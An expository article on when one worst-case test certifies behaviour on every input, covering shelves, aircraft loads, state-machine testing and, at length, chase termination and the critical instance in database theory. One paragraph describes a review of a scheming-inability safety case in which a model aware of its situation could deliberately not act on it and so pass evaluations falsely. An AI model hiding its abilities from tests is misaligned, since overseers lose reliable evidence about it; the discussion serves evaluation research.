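# When testing one worst-case input certifies behaviour on every input

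## What has to be true for one test to cover every input?

A test of a machine, a program or a bridge normally gives information only about the input tried. But if a system that fails on some input must also fail on one particular input, then passing on that particular input shows that the system passes on every input. An input that has this property for every system in a stated class is a canonical test case. Canonical test cases appear in database theory, the study of algorithms and structural engineering, and some arguments about the safety of AI systems have the same form.

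Suppose a carpenter rates a shelf for 50 kilograms and tests it by spreading 50 kilograms of sandbags along it. If the shelf holds, there is no need to repeat the test with lighter loads, because less weight spread the same way puts less stress on the wood and screws. A shelf too weak for 12 kilograms would have failed under 50. One test therefore covers every load up to 50 kilograms, but only because the carpenter already knew that lighter loads cause less stress, which the test itself did not show.

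### The argument and its premises

A system here is anything that takes an input and produces an outcome. A specification divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, and the system fails on an input when it produces an unacceptable outcome. The inputs also need a covering order, which is a ranking written x ≤ y and read "x is below y". This is meant to imply that if the system fails on x, it also fails on y.

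The covering order has to be a preorder. That asks two things of it: every input lies below itself, and if x is below y and y is below z, then x is below z. A preorder may leave some pairs unranked. It may also put two different inputs each below the other, as with a bag of sand and a bag of nails of equal weight. (A partial order forbids that last arrangement, which is the only difference between the two.)

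A function is monotone when its output never falls as the input moves up the order. If a failure is scored as 1 and a pass as 0, failure is monotone when a system that fails on an input also fails on every input above it.

A greatest element is an input that lies above every other input. A maximal element is an input with nothing strictly above it, which is a weaker condition. Suppose a van's maker permits up to 1,000 kilograms in the hold or up to 300 on the roof, but not both. Each of those full loads is maximal because no permitted load exceeds it, but neither lies above the other, so the van has no greatest load.

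With t standing for the test input, the argument needs three premises:

1. Every input that can occur lies below t.
2. Failure carries upward: if the system fails on x, and x ≤ y, it fails on y.
3. The test at t reports correctly whether the system fails there.

Together, the premises imply that a system that passes the test at t does not fail on any input that can occur. Suppose the system did fail on some such input x. By the first premise, x lies below t. By the second, the system then also fails on t, and by the third, the test reports that failure, so the system does not pass.

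The proof uses only the half of the third premise that rules out false passes, which would invalidate the certificate. If the test sometimes fails a good shelf, the carpenter loses that shelf, but a certificate based on a pass is still valid.

If the order has no greatest element, a tester can replace t with several inputs, provided that every input lies at or below at least one of them. In a finite order, testing the maximal elements is enough, so the van needs two tests. An infinite order may have no maximal elements. For example, a shelf with no rated limit has no heaviest load to test.

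Aircraft structures have several maximal loads. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Proof of Structure* (2014), calls for compliance under "each critical loading condition", and a manufacturer who relies on tests alone has to choose load conditions that cover all the critical ones. Tests to ultimate load often bend the specimen permanently, which limits how many a manufacturer can run. The guidance therefore allows an envelope approach, in which engineers combine load cases that are critical for different sections of the structure into one test.

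### Dropping one premise at a time

Without the first premise, a 60-kilogram load is a counterexample. The pass at 50 kilograms was genuine, but it gave no information about heavier loads.

For the second, we can replace the fixed shelf with a light board that rests loose on two brackets, with both ends overhanging. The board stays put under fifty kilograms spread along its whole length, but a single ten-kilogram box on one end tips it over. So when loads are ordered by weight, failure at one load doesn't imply failure at every heavier load. The same problem can occur in roofs with purlins, the horizontal beams that carry roof sheeting and often run continuously over several supports. O'Rourke (2023) explains in *Partial Loads* that reducing the snow on one span can increase the stress or deflection in the next. Clearing snow off part of a roof can create this pattern. A purlin that holds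 under full snow might therefore fail under a smaller amount, and engineers check three loading cases for such beams.

The third premise fails in the workshop if the sandbags marked 50 kilograms hold only 30. It also fails if the tested object differs from the ones in use. An aircraft manufacturer breaks one specimen and sells hundreds of others, and the metal varies from batch to batch. So for structure that has a single load path and is certified by tests alone, the FAA guidance requires higher test loads and offers a factor of 1.15 for metallic materials.

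An AI system's own behaviour during a test can make the result misleading. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. One of those abilities is situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. The evaluations measured actions, such as modifying a configuration file or opening log files. Neither a model without situational awareness nor one that had it but chose not to act on it would do these things. If "failure" means that the model has the ability, the second model produces a false pass whatever t is chosen.

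### The mirror form

Sometimes success in one state instead guarantees success in every state above it. Reliability engineers describe a plant's state by listing which components work, and one state is above another when it has the same components working and perhaps more. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls a system monotone when repairing failed parts never makes a working system fail, and breaking parts never makes a failed one work. If an engineer shuts off all but two pumps and such a plant still runs, it will also run with any larger set of pumps that includes those two.

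If success carries upward, a pass at the least element, the input below all the others, certifies every input. This is the first argument with the order reversed, because "success carries upward" and "failure carries downward" are the same statement. The number of tests needed likewise depends on the lowest inputs instead of the highest. If the owner promises operation with any one of five pumps out, no single state lies below the rest, so the engineer needs five tests, one per pump.

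*Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2024) compares ReLU, a function common in neural networks that returns 0 for negative numbers and leaves the others unchanged, with a program that computes the absolute value. Suppose that a later step divides by the output, so an output of 0 counts as failure. ReLU meets the condition because its output never falls as its input rises. If it returns something above 0 at the smallest input in a range, it does so throughout the range, and one run is enough. The absolute value falls and then rises. It returns 7 at both −7 and 7, so a tester who checked only the ends of that range would miss the 0 in the middle.

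When a system responds monotonically to its inputs, a test result applies beyond the point tested, even if that point is neither the greatest nor the least. Bousquet (2010), in *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints*, studies slow computer simulations of structures in which raising any input moves the structure towards safety. One safe run shows that every point above it, in a region he calls "safety-dominated", is also safe, and one failed run shows that every point below it also fails. Suppose there are two independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A safe run at (0.2, 0.3) certifies everything above that point, which is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the possibilities, so the probability of failure is at most 44%. A failed run at (0.1, 0.1) then shows that the probability is at least 1%. Both bounds are certain, not statistical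 estimates, but classifying the points that neither run covers takes more simulations.

### A certificate for a class of systems

The second premise is false for some systems. For any collection of tests and any input left out of it, some conceivable system passes every test and fails on that input. So if the tester assumes nothing about the system, each test covers only its own input.

A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and it changes state and produces an output with each input it reads. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any such machine and any experiment on it, other, distinguishable machines would have given the same outcome, as quoted in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012). Fields concludes that finite observation can put a lower bound on how many states a machine has, but not an upper bound. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of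 Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives the short proof: if the longest test has N inputs, a machine may behave correctly for N inputs and go wrong after that.

Edsger Dijkstra asserted in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Three years later, Goodenough and Gerhart replied in *Toward a theory of test data selection* with a theorem that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the criterion for choosing test sets to have two properties, which *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, summarises. The criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set meeting it passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set meeting the criterion reveals it. When a criterion has both properties, a program that passes one such set is correct, because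 an error that made any of the sets fail would make them all fail. However, Zhu and colleagues report that no computable criterion has both properties, a limit that researchers recognised by 1976. Tests therefore cannot show that programs in general are free of errors, but they can do so for a program the tester knows enough about.

Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, made that knowledge part of the definition of a test. In his definition, a set of tests must come with hypotheses about the program and an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. The tester must then show that the hypotheses and a successful test together imply correctness. The oracle plays the role of the third premise above, and the second premise belongs among the hypotheses. Stronger hypotheses permit fewer tests. In Bernot's limiting case, which he calls the "lazy example",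 the hypothesis is that the program is correct, so no tests are needed.

For a class K of systems, an input x lies below an input y when every system in K that fails on x also fails on y. This relation is a preorder. An input t is a canonical test case for K when every system in K that fails on some input also fails on t, which is the same as t being a greatest element of the preorder. Adding systems to K can only remove relations between inputs. If K contains a system that fails only on x, then x lies below no other input, so only x could be a canonical test case. For some classes in database theory, a greatest element exists and is easy to write down. It is the critical instance, a database with one constant and every possible fact about it.

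Many classes with no single canonical case still have a finite test set, which is a set of inputs on which every faulty system in the class fails at least once. Testers of state machines call such a set exhaustive or complete, and the fault domain is their term for the class of machines they consider. The classical way to construct one is the W-method, which uses a specification and two lists of words, one to reach each state and one to tell the states apart. Each test is a word from the first list, then at most k + 1 arbitrary letters, then a word from the second list. Together, the tests catch every faulty machine with up to k more states than the specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to further kinds of automata.

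In one of their examples, the specification has four states, reads the letters *a* and *b*, and accepts a word when its second-to-last letter is *a*. The empty word, *a*, *aa* and *ab* reach the four states, and running the empty word and *a* from each state distinguishes all four. With k set to 0, the recipe yields 14 words of at most four letters.

A tester who records the machine's verdict after every letter needs fewer tests. Vaandrager and Melse observe that a machine that passes a test also passes every shorter test that forms its beginning, so only the maximal tests, those that do not begin a longer test, need to be run. This gives a covering order for any machine that reads its input in sequence. If the machine fails a test, it also fails every longer test that begins the same way, because later letters cannot change an earlier verdict. Here the maximal words are ba, aaaa, aaba, abaa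 and abba. If a machine with at most four states gives the right verdicts throughout these five runs, it gives the right verdict on every word.

That guarantee depends mostly on the restriction to four states, which the five runs do not confirm. A machine with more states could match the specification for four letters and depart from it at the fifth. The tester can allow for extra states by raising k, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a black-box tester usually has no sensible way to keep the number of extra states small, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program may double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the machine lies within k steps of a state that a known list of inputs reaches. This admits far larger machines, but it is still an assumption about how the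 machine was built.

Testing cannot establish the second premise without trying every input, so the premise has to come from knowledge of the system's structure. Testing can still refute it with a single pair of inputs, if the system fails on the lower one and passes on the higher one. US rules on the flight qualities of large aircraft apply to every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of compliance* requires a systematic investigation of each probable combination wherever compliance "cannot be reasonably inferred" from those already investigated.

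Toxicologists disagree about whether a higher dose of a chemical always has a greater effect. Regulators give animals high doses and infer what low doses do to humans, on a principle that goes back to Paracelsus in the 16th century, usually paraphrased as "the dose makes the poison". According to *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity*, this inference is sound only if the effect always increases with the dose, and for chemicals that interfere with hormones the curve may reverse direction. The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses*, by contrast, considers the existing approach valid overall, but recommends further investigation when the reversal occurs at low doses, where a high-dose test would mislead. Settling the question requires low-dose data or an understanding of the mechanism, not more high-dose tests.

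### Red-teaming, average scores and hard cases

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs on which a system misbehaves. Finding one proves that the system fails, but an unsuccessful search covers only the inputs it tried, and what it suggests about the rest depends on how good the searchers were. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a bound for the worst case. If a hidden rule scatters the bad inputs at random over a fraction ε of all inputs, then m queries find one with probability at most mε, even if the searcher uses earlier answers to choose each query. If one input in a million is bad, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of finding one. Real flaws are seldom scattered this way, and a good red team exploits that. The canonical test doesn't need to rely on this, but only because the second premise has already excluded systems with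 such scattered failures. Certifying a system without monotonicity takes far more work.

An average score instead measures how often the system fails on inputs drawn from a particular source. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and sold to someone who drives in snow every day. The score may be accurate for the test data but useless to that buyer. Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling. If a failure occurs in one draw out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A pass on a canonical case holds for any mix of inputs, but a failure there gives no information about how often the system will fail in use. For example, the shelf that breaks at 50 kilograms may never fall because it only ever holds ten kilograms of paperbacks.

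A case chosen because it looks hard is easy to mistake for a canonical test. A system that fails on one input need not fail on another that people consider harder, and experts misjudge difficulty even in fields much older than machine learning. In *Partial-Span Live Loading Effects*, Hsiao worked through the design of a three-storey steel frame and found that loading only some of the spans was more critical than loading all of them, although full load looks like the worst case. This was true both for the strength the members needed and for how far the whole frame moved sideways. Hsiao found this by analysing the partial patterns as well as the full one; a pass under full load would not have revealed it.

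## How does one critical database settle termination on every database, and when does it mislead?

Database theorists treat a database as a finite set of facts. A fact names a relation and the constants it holds between: Bicycle(b) records that b is a bicycle, and HasPart(b, w) that w is a part of b. A database often comes with rules about what else must be true. Some rules only restate facts, such as "if x has y as a part, then y is part of x". Others require something to exist without identifying it, such as "every bicycle has a wheel":

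Bicycle(x) → ∃y HasPart(x, y) ∧ Wheel(y)

The symbol ∃y means "there is some y", and ∧ means "and". The part before the arrow is the rule's body, and the part after it is the head. Both kinds of rule are called existential rules, or tuple-generating dependencies.

The chase is an algorithm that works out what follows from a database and its rules. It finds facts that match a rule's body, fires the rule by adding the facts in its head, and repeats until nothing new follows. Where a head requires something to exist, the chase creates a new value to stand for it. From Bicycle(b), the rule above produces an unnamed wheel n, with the facts HasPart(b, n) and Wheel(n).

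If the chase stops, the result is a finite database that satisfies every rule and contains only what the data and rules imply. Users can query it like any other database. *All-Instances Restricted Chase Termination* (Gogacz, Marcinkowski and Pieris, 2019) mentions two common uses of the chase: answering queries under constraints, and data exchange, which moves data from one database design to another.

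But the chase does not always stop. *Restricted Chase Termination* (Carral, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every bicycle has a wheel and every wheel is part of a bicycle. The chase can invent a wheel for the first bicycle, a second bicycle for that wheel, a wheel for the second bicycle, and so on. People usually write rules before they know what data will arrive, so they want to know whether the chase will stop on every database. There are infinitely many databases, but for some versions of the chase, trying one is enough.

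### Versions of the chase

The oblivious chase fires a rule once for every match of its body, even if the head is already true. The restricted (or standard) chase fires a rule only if the head is not yet true for that match.

*Anatomy of the chase* (Grahne and Onet, 2013) compares the versions on a small example. Suppose R(x, y) means that customer x placed order y, and S(x, z) means that customer x has address z. The rule R(x, y) → ∃z S(x, z) requires everyone who has placed an order to have an address. Customer a has placed orders b and c and has a known address, d. The restricted chase adds nothing, because customer a already has an address. The oblivious chase applies the rule once for each order and creates two more addresses.

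The semi-oblivious chase lies between these two and fires once for each choice of the values that the head reuses. Here the head reuses only the customer, so it creates one address. The core chase, which fires all the unsatisfied matches together and then removes redundant facts, adds nothing in this example.

The restricted chase does more work at each step than the oblivious chase because it checks whether the head is already true, but it builds smaller databases and stops in more cases. With the rule R(x, y) → ∃z R(x, z) and the single fact R(a, b), the restricted chase adds nothing, while the oblivious chase keeps adding R(a, n₁), R(a, n₂) and so on forever. Gogacz and colleagues note that efficient implementations of the restricted chase are now available.

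### The critical instance theorem

The critical instance contains every possible fact about a single constant, written ★ here. If the rules use a one-place relation A and a two-place relation R, the critical instance is {A(★), R(★, ★)}.

Marnette (2009), in *Generalized schema-mappings*, proved that the oblivious chase stops on every database if and only if it stops on the critical instance. One direction is immediate, because the critical instance is itself a database. The other direction requires a covering order and a proof that failure (here, running for ever) on one database implies failure on every database above it in that order.

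One database lies below another in the order when there is a homomorphism from the first to the second. A homomorphism here is a map that carries every fact of the first database to a fact of the second, and it may send any constant to any other. Sending every constant to ★ turns any fact over these relations into a fact of the critical instance, so the critical instance is the greatest element.

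Comparing the number of steps in the two runs is not enough to show that if the chase fails to terminate on some database, it also fails to terminate on the critical instance. Suppose the rule is A(x) → ∃y R(x, y) and a database has a thousand A-facts. The oblivious chase fires a thousand times on this database but only once on the critical instance, because the map sends all thousand facts to A(★) and their firings merge. Step counts alone therefore don't rule out that a finite run on the critical instance could correspond to an infinite run on another database.

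The proof therefore tracks each invented value by a name that records how it arose, which merging cannot change. If the rule R(x, y) → ∃z R(y, z) fires on R(a, b), the new value is f(a, b), and the new fact is R(b, f(a, b)). If the rule then fires on that fact, the next value is f(b, f(a, b)). Constants have depth 0, and an invented value is one level deeper than the deepest value inside its brackets, so these two values have depths 1 and 2. A rule that invents several values uses a different letter for each.

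Suppose that the rules mention no constants, and let D be any database. The proof has four steps.

1. Let h be the map that replaces every constant with ★, including constants inside brackets. It sends f(b, f(a, b)) to f(★, f(★, ★)). Replacing one constant with another leaves the brackets as they were, so h preserves depth.
2. Whenever the chase derives a fact from D, it also derives the image of that fact under h from the critical instance. This holds for the facts of D itself. Suppose it holds for everything derived so far, and a rule now fires. The images of the matched facts are present in the other run, so the same rule has a match there, and the oblivious chase fires on every match. It names the new value after the images of the matched values, and that name is exactly the image of the new name in the run on D. The images of the new facts therefore appear too.
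3. If the chase stops on the critical instance, it has invented finitely many values, and one of them has the greatest depth, d. By the first two steps, no value in the run on D is deeper than d.
4. D has finitely many constants, and the rules supply finitely many letters such as f, so there are only finitely many possible values of depth d or less. Finitely many values allow finitely many matches, each of which fires once. The chase therefore stops on D.

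An infinite run on a finite database must produce ever deeper values, and the map sends these to ever deeper values on the critical instance.

The theorem doesn't help predict how long a run on real data will take. If f takes two arguments, ten constants allow up to 110 values of depth 1 or less and 12,110 of depth 2 or less. The critical instance, with its single constant, allows at most 2 and 5. A run can therefore be short on the critical instance and very long on a company's customer records.

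The proof also works if h is a homomorphism from D to another database, so if the chase fails to terminate on D, it fails to terminate on every database to which D has a homomorphism. The proof also covers the semi-oblivious chase if names list only the values that the head reuses.

Rules that mention constants need a larger critical database. For example, the oblivious chase with the rule R(x, b) → ∃z R(z, b), where b is a constant, never stops on {R(a, b)}, because each new fact matches the body again. On {R(★, ★)} the body has no match, since ★ is not b, so testing that database alone would wrongly indicate that the chase always stops. Karimi, Zhang and You (2020), in *Restricted Chase Termination for Existential Rules*, give the general definition, in which the critical database contains every possible fact over ★ and the constants in the rules. For this rule, that database has four facts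 instead of one, and the chase runs for ever on it.

### Running the test

For the rule A(x) → ∃y R(x, y), the critical instance is {A(★), R(★, ★)}. The rule fires once, on A(★), and adds R(★, f(★)). It never produces another A-fact, so the chase stops. Therefore, the oblivious chase with this rule stops on every database, including one that needs a thousand firings.

For the rule R(x, y) → ∃z R(y, z), the critical instance is {R(★, ★)}. The first firing adds R(★, n₁). Since n₁ is now the second argument of a fact, the rule fires again and adds R(n₁, n₂), then R(n₂, n₃), and so on without end.

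The test can also show that the chase terminates for rules that seem to loop. Marx and Carral (2020) work through two such rules in *Exercise 12*, a set of solutions for a database theory course. Under the first rule, anything with property B also has property A and stands in relation S to something. Under the second, anything with both A and C stands in relation R to something that has property B. Each rule seems able to trigger the other, and the pair fails weak acyclicity, a well-known check for loops in the places where values can travel. On the critical instance, however, the chase adds only five facts. The second rule creates a new value g(★) with B(g(★)), and the first rule then adds A(g(★)). The second rule would need C(g(★)) to continue, but neither rule produces C-facts, so the chase stops. It therefore stops on every database.

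A failure, by contrast, might involve only databases that nobody will ever have. The rule R(x, x) → ∃z R(x, z) ∧ R(z, z) runs forever on the critical instance. But if R(x, y) means that x is a parent of y, no correct database contains a fact of the form R(x, x), so the rule never fires. The theorem covers every possible database, including those that make no sense, so a tester who knows more about the data may be able to accept rules that fail the test.

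### One test may be impossible to finish

The tester has an answer if the chase stops on the critical instance, but if it is still running after a week, the tester can't tell whether it will ever stop.

No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether the chase on the critical instance stops. Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved this in 2014 with a reduction that Carral and colleagues describe. The reduction turns any counter machine, a simple computer that stores whole numbers and can raise them, lower them and check whether they are zero, into a set of rules for which the chase on the critical instance stops if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided the first question would therefore decide the second, and no algorithm can do that for every counter machine. *All-Instances Oblivious Chase Termination is Undecidable for Single-Head Binary TGDs* (Bednarczyk, Ferens and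 Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2020) shows that the problem remains undecidable when every relation has two places and every head is a single fact, as in many real-world rule sets.

Termination can be undecidable even for a class of rules where an algorithm can answer every query of a standard kind, including when the chase runs for ever. Larroque and Manière (2026), in *Will My Favorite Chases Terminate if Evaluating Conjunctive Queries Does?*, constructed such a class, with termination undecidable for all four versions of the chase. Their rules build a chain of invented values. Each value separately simulates a counter machine, using the chain as its supply of numbers, and the chain grows by one only when the simulation reaches the end of the chain. The chain is therefore infinite unless the machine halts, in which case the simulation eventually falls short of the end and the chain stops growing.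 Running the semi-oblivious chase to depth 2q + 1 is still enough to answer a query with q facts, because nothing further along the chain could change the answer.

The theorem still makes the problem easier. For the oblivious chase, a single finite run on the critical database confirms that the rules stop on every database, so a tester who waits long enough can confirm any set of rules that always stops. The core chase has no such test, and Carral and colleagues place its termination problem in a strictly harder class, where no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every true case, however long it runs.

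In practice, testers can stop the run early. Marx and Carral describe a check called model-faithful acyclicity, which runs the semi-oblivious chase on the critical instance until it either stops or produces a cyclic value, one in which a letter appears inside its own brackets, such as f(f(★)). One of these must happen because only finitely many values are not cyclic. If the chase stops before producing a cyclic value, it will stop on every database.

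The chase may still terminate when a cyclic value appears. One example is the rule C(u) ∧ E(u, x) → ∃y E(x, y). On the critical instance {C(★), E(★, ★)}, it first adds E(★, n₁) and then E(n₁, n₂). The value n₂ arose from n₁ by the same rule, so it is cyclic and the check rejects the rule. But the chase stops after these two steps, because another firing would need C(n₁), which never appears. The check wrongly rejects some rule sets in exchange for always giving an answer. Carral and colleagues report that checks of this kind, together with similar ones that detect non-termination, settle whether the chase terminates for a large proportion of real-world rule sets.

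An algorithm can also decide whether the oblivious chase always stops when the rules are all linear or all guarded. A rule is linear if its body is a single fact, and guarded if one fact in the body contains all the body's variables. For guarded rules, the time needed may grow doubly exponentially. Gogacz and colleagues point out that all known results of this kind rely heavily on the critical instance.

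### When extra facts stop the chase

The rule R(x, y) → ∃z R(y, z) behaves quite differently under the restricted chase. On {R(★, ★)}, the only match sets both x and y to ★, and the rule requires some z with R(★, z). The existing fact R(★, ★) satisfies this with z = ★, so the chase stops without firing the rule.

On the one-fact database {R(a, b)}, the rule requires a fact R(b, z), and there is none. The chase adds R(b, n₁), which then requires a fact R(n₁, z), and so on forever, even though the chase terminates on the fullest possible database. Only one match is unsatisfied at any time, so the order of firing makes no difference.

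If the rules contain no constants, the restricted chase always stops at once on the critical instance, because choosing ★ for every value that a rule's head requires makes the head true. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether the chase stops on every database for such rules.

The proof fails at its second step under the restricted chase. When a rule fires in the run on D, the images of the matched facts still form a match in the critical instance, but the rule may not fire there, because the restricted chase fires a rule only if no suitable value already exists. Adding facts can supply such a value and so suppress the rule. Merging constants can do the same, as when a and b become one constant and R(a, b) becomes R(a, a). Both changes move a database up the order, so failure on one database no longer implies failure on every database above it.

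Testing the database with the fewest facts instead would not work either. The restricted chase with this rule never stops on {R(a, b)}. If we add R(b, b), it stops at once, because b now has a successor. If we then add R(b, c), it runs forever again, because c has none. The chase stops exactly when every value in the second place of some fact also occurs in the first place of some fact. Adding facts can make that condition true or false, so knowing whether the chase stops on one database is not enough to tell whether it stops on a larger or smaller one.

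Karimi and colleagues state that no critical database exists for the restricted chase. The results that Carral and colleagues collect allow a more precise statement for one version of the problem, which asks whether every database has at least one firing order that stops. No procedure can turn every set of rules into a finite list of test databases, however long, that settles this question. If one could, a tester could confirm any positive answer by finding one finite run for each database on the list. But this problem belongs to the same harder class as termination of the core chase, where no procedure can confirm every positive answer.

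### Testing a version that stops less often

A tester who plans to use the restricted chase can still run the oblivious or semi-oblivious chase on the critical instance. According to Larroque and Manière, if the oblivious chase stops on every database, so does the semi-oblivious chase, and if the semi-oblivious chase does, so does the restricted chase, whatever order the rules fire in. So if either of the first two stops on the critical instance, the restricted chase stops on every database. The semi-oblivious chase is the better test because it rejects fewer safe rules. For example, it stops with R(x, y) → ∃z R(x, z), while the oblivious chase does not.

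Larroque and Manière use this method in their proof. When the counter machine halts, they show that the oblivious chase stops on the critical instance, which settles termination for all four versions of the chase. When the machine does not halt, they have to show that even the core chase runs for ever. For this they start from a database with one fact, because the critical instance contains a loop that would allow the whole chain to collapse onto a single value.

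The drawback is that the method rejects some rules that are safe under the restricted chase. Karimi and colleagues give an example based on access to laboratories:

HasKey(x, y) → ∃u Enters(x, u) ∧ KeyOpens(y, u)

Enters(x, y) → ∃v HasKey(x, v) ∧ KeyOpens(v, y)

The first rule says that anyone with a key can enter some lab that the key opens. The second says that anyone who can enter a lab has a key to it. The semi-oblivious chase creates a new lab for every key and a new key for every lab, so it never stops. The restricted chase, starting from HasKey(a, b), creates one lab that b opens. Since a already has a key to that lab, the second rule adds nothing and the chase stops.

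### The order of firing matters

With the oblivious chase, the order in which rules fire affects only when each fact appears, so one run on a database shows whether every run on it would stop. With the restricted chase, the order can also determine whether a run stops. This breaks another of the three premises, because one successful run on a database does not rule out failure on that same database.

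Leclère, Mugnier and colleagues (2018), in *A Single Approach to Decide Chase Termination on Linear Existential Rules*, illustrate this by adding a second rule to the earlier example:

R(x, y) → ∃z R(y, z)

R(x, y) → R(y, y)

Suppose the chase starts from {R(a, b)}. If the second rule fires first, it adds R(b, b), which satisfies both rules, and the chase stops. If the first rule fires first, it adds R(b, n₁). The second rule can then add R(b, b), but n₁ still lacks a successor. If the first rule adds R(n₁, n₂) before the second rule adds R(n₁, n₁), n₂ now lacks a successor, and the chase can continue this way forever.

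This infinite run is fair, as definitions of the chase require. In a fair run, every match must eventually either fire or become satisfied. Here each match of the second rule does fire, but always one step too late.

The bicycle rules show how applying rules in a good order can help the chase stop. Once the first bicycle has a wheel, the chase can record that the wheel is part of that bicycle. The rule that every wheel is part of a bicycle is then satisfied, and the chase stops. If the chase applies that rule before recording this, it creates a second bicycle. Marx and Carral give rules of nearly the same form and point out that the restricted chase stops on every database if the rules that create no new objects always go first. A programmer who controls the order can therefore use rules that don't guarantee termination under an arbitrary order.

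Checking whether every order stops on a given database by following all the orders in parallel may take forever, even if every fair run is finite. Carral and colleagues show this with an example in which one rule keeps creating new values, each linked to a constant b. A second rule gives b a property that satisfies the first rule for every value linked to b. Fairness requires the second rule to fire at some point, after which the chase stops, but the first rule can fire any number of times before that, so there is no limit on the length of the finite runs. Carral and colleagues call this device an emergency brake and use it to prove that deciding whether every order stops is much harder than earlier work had claimed, even for a single database.

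### Test sets for restricted kinds of rule

Part of the theorem still holds for the restricted chase when the rules are limited in form. Leclère and colleagues prove this for linear rules with single heads, in which the body and the head are each one fact. With these rules, the chase stops on every database if and only if it stops on every database with a single fact.

Only the relation and the pattern of equal constants matter, because the rules mention no constants. A relation with two places needs two tests, R(a, b) and R(a, a), one with three places needs five, and one with four needs fifteen. Together, these tests form a finite test set for the class, although no single one is enough. For R(x, y) → ∃z R(y, z), {R(a, a)} passes and {R(a, b)} fails, so the set detects the non-termination that the critical instance misses.

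Single facts are enough because each firing of a linear rule depends on just one earlier fact, so every new fact in an infinite run descends from one of the original facts. Since there are finitely many original facts, at least one has infinitely many descendants. If we remove all the other original facts and their descendants, the remaining firings can still take place, because if no fact satisfied a head in the larger database, none does in the smaller one. So this one fact is enough to start an infinite run.

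This argument has a gap, because the reduced run may not be fair. Leclère and colleagues filled it by proving that if single-head linear rules allow an infinite run, they also allow a fair infinite run. Gogacz and colleagues extended this result to all single-head rules.

The result fails when a head contains two facts. Gerlach, Larroque and colleagues, in *About the Multi-Head Linear Restricted Chase Termination*, give this example:

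R(x, u, u) → ∃y R(x, y, u) ∧ R(y, u, u)

R(y, u, u) → R(u, u, u)

From R(a, b, b), the first rule can fire forever if the second never does. But firing the second rule once adds R(b, b, b), and b then serves as the required y for every x. Every fair run therefore stops, although an unfair run can be infinite. Splitting a two-fact head into several single-head rules doesn't avoid the problem, because this can change whether the restricted chase stops, as Leclère and colleagues note.

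Gerlach and colleagues nevertheless proved in 2025 that an algorithm can decide termination for linear rules with larger heads. They still need only one starting fact of each pattern, but instead of running the chase on each fact, they write a logical formula that is true of a certain infinite tree exactly when that fact can lead to an infinite fair run. A known algorithm decides whether such formulas are true.

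Guarded rules can combine several facts in one body, so databases with a single fact no longer suffice. Gogacz and colleagues prove that, for guarded rules with single heads, if any database leads to an infinite run, an acyclic one does too. A database is acyclic if its facts can be arranged in a tree so that the facts mentioning any given constant are connected. There are infinitely many acyclic databases, so this does not give a finite test set, but their tree shape again allows a logical algorithm to examine all of them together. Sticky rules limit how variables shared between the facts of a body can disappear in later steps. For these rules, the same researchers decide termination with automata that read infinite sequences.

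Karimi and colleagues use a different test that does not require rules of a special form. They look at cycles in which rules trigger one another, and build test databases, called restricted critical databases, to check whether the restricted chase can complete such a cycle. If it cannot complete any cycle up to a chosen level of nesting, the chase stops on every database. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, and the tester can try again with deeper nesting. Among ontologies collected from the web, they found many that contained cycles but still had a finite chase.

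For rules with larger heads, Larroque and Manière list both the guarded and the sticky case of restricted termination as open in 2026.

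## Which other problems have a canonical test case, and how many cases do they need?

Testing the critical instance shows whether the oblivious chase terminates on every database, because every database maps to it. These maps order the databases, and in the same order a much smaller database can show whether one query always implies another. Tests for sorting networks and real-time schedulers use other orders, and a sorting network needs many tests.

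### Comparing two queries on one database

A conjunctive query asks whether certain facts occur together. Let F(x, y) mean that person x follows person y online. The query

∃x ∃y F(x, y) ∧ F(y, x)

is true of a database that contains a mutual follow. Different variables may stand for the same person, so someone who follows their own account also counts.

A query Q1 is contained in a query Q2 if every database that satisfies Q1 also satisfies Q2. If each query is contained in the other, they are equivalent, and database software can run whichever is faster. Chandra and Merlin (1977), in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, give an extreme example with six variables, in which R must relate each of x₁, x₃ and x₅ to each of x₂, x₄ and x₆. With n constants in the database, trying every combination takes time proportional to n⁶. But any fact R(a, b) makes the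 query true, because x₁, x₃ and x₅ can all be a and the other three can all be b, so the software only has to check whether R contains a fact.

The canonical database of a query has one constant for each variable and one fact for each condition. Q1 is contained in Q2 exactly when Q2 is true of the canonical database of Q1. Chandra and Merlin called this database the natural model and used it to prove a theorem about equivalence. Suciu (2026) states the version for containment in *CSE599d*.

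For example, let Q1 be the mutual-follow query, and let Q2 ask for a chain of three follows:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w F(x, y) ∧ F(y, z) ∧ F(z, w)

The canonical database of Q1 is {F(a, b), F(b, a)}. It contains the chain a, b, a, b, so Q2 is true of it, and therefore every database with a mutual follow has a chain of three follows. The canonical database of Q2 is {F(a, b), F(b, c), F(c, d)}. Nobody in it follows anyone back, so this database is a counterexample to Q2 being contained in Q1.

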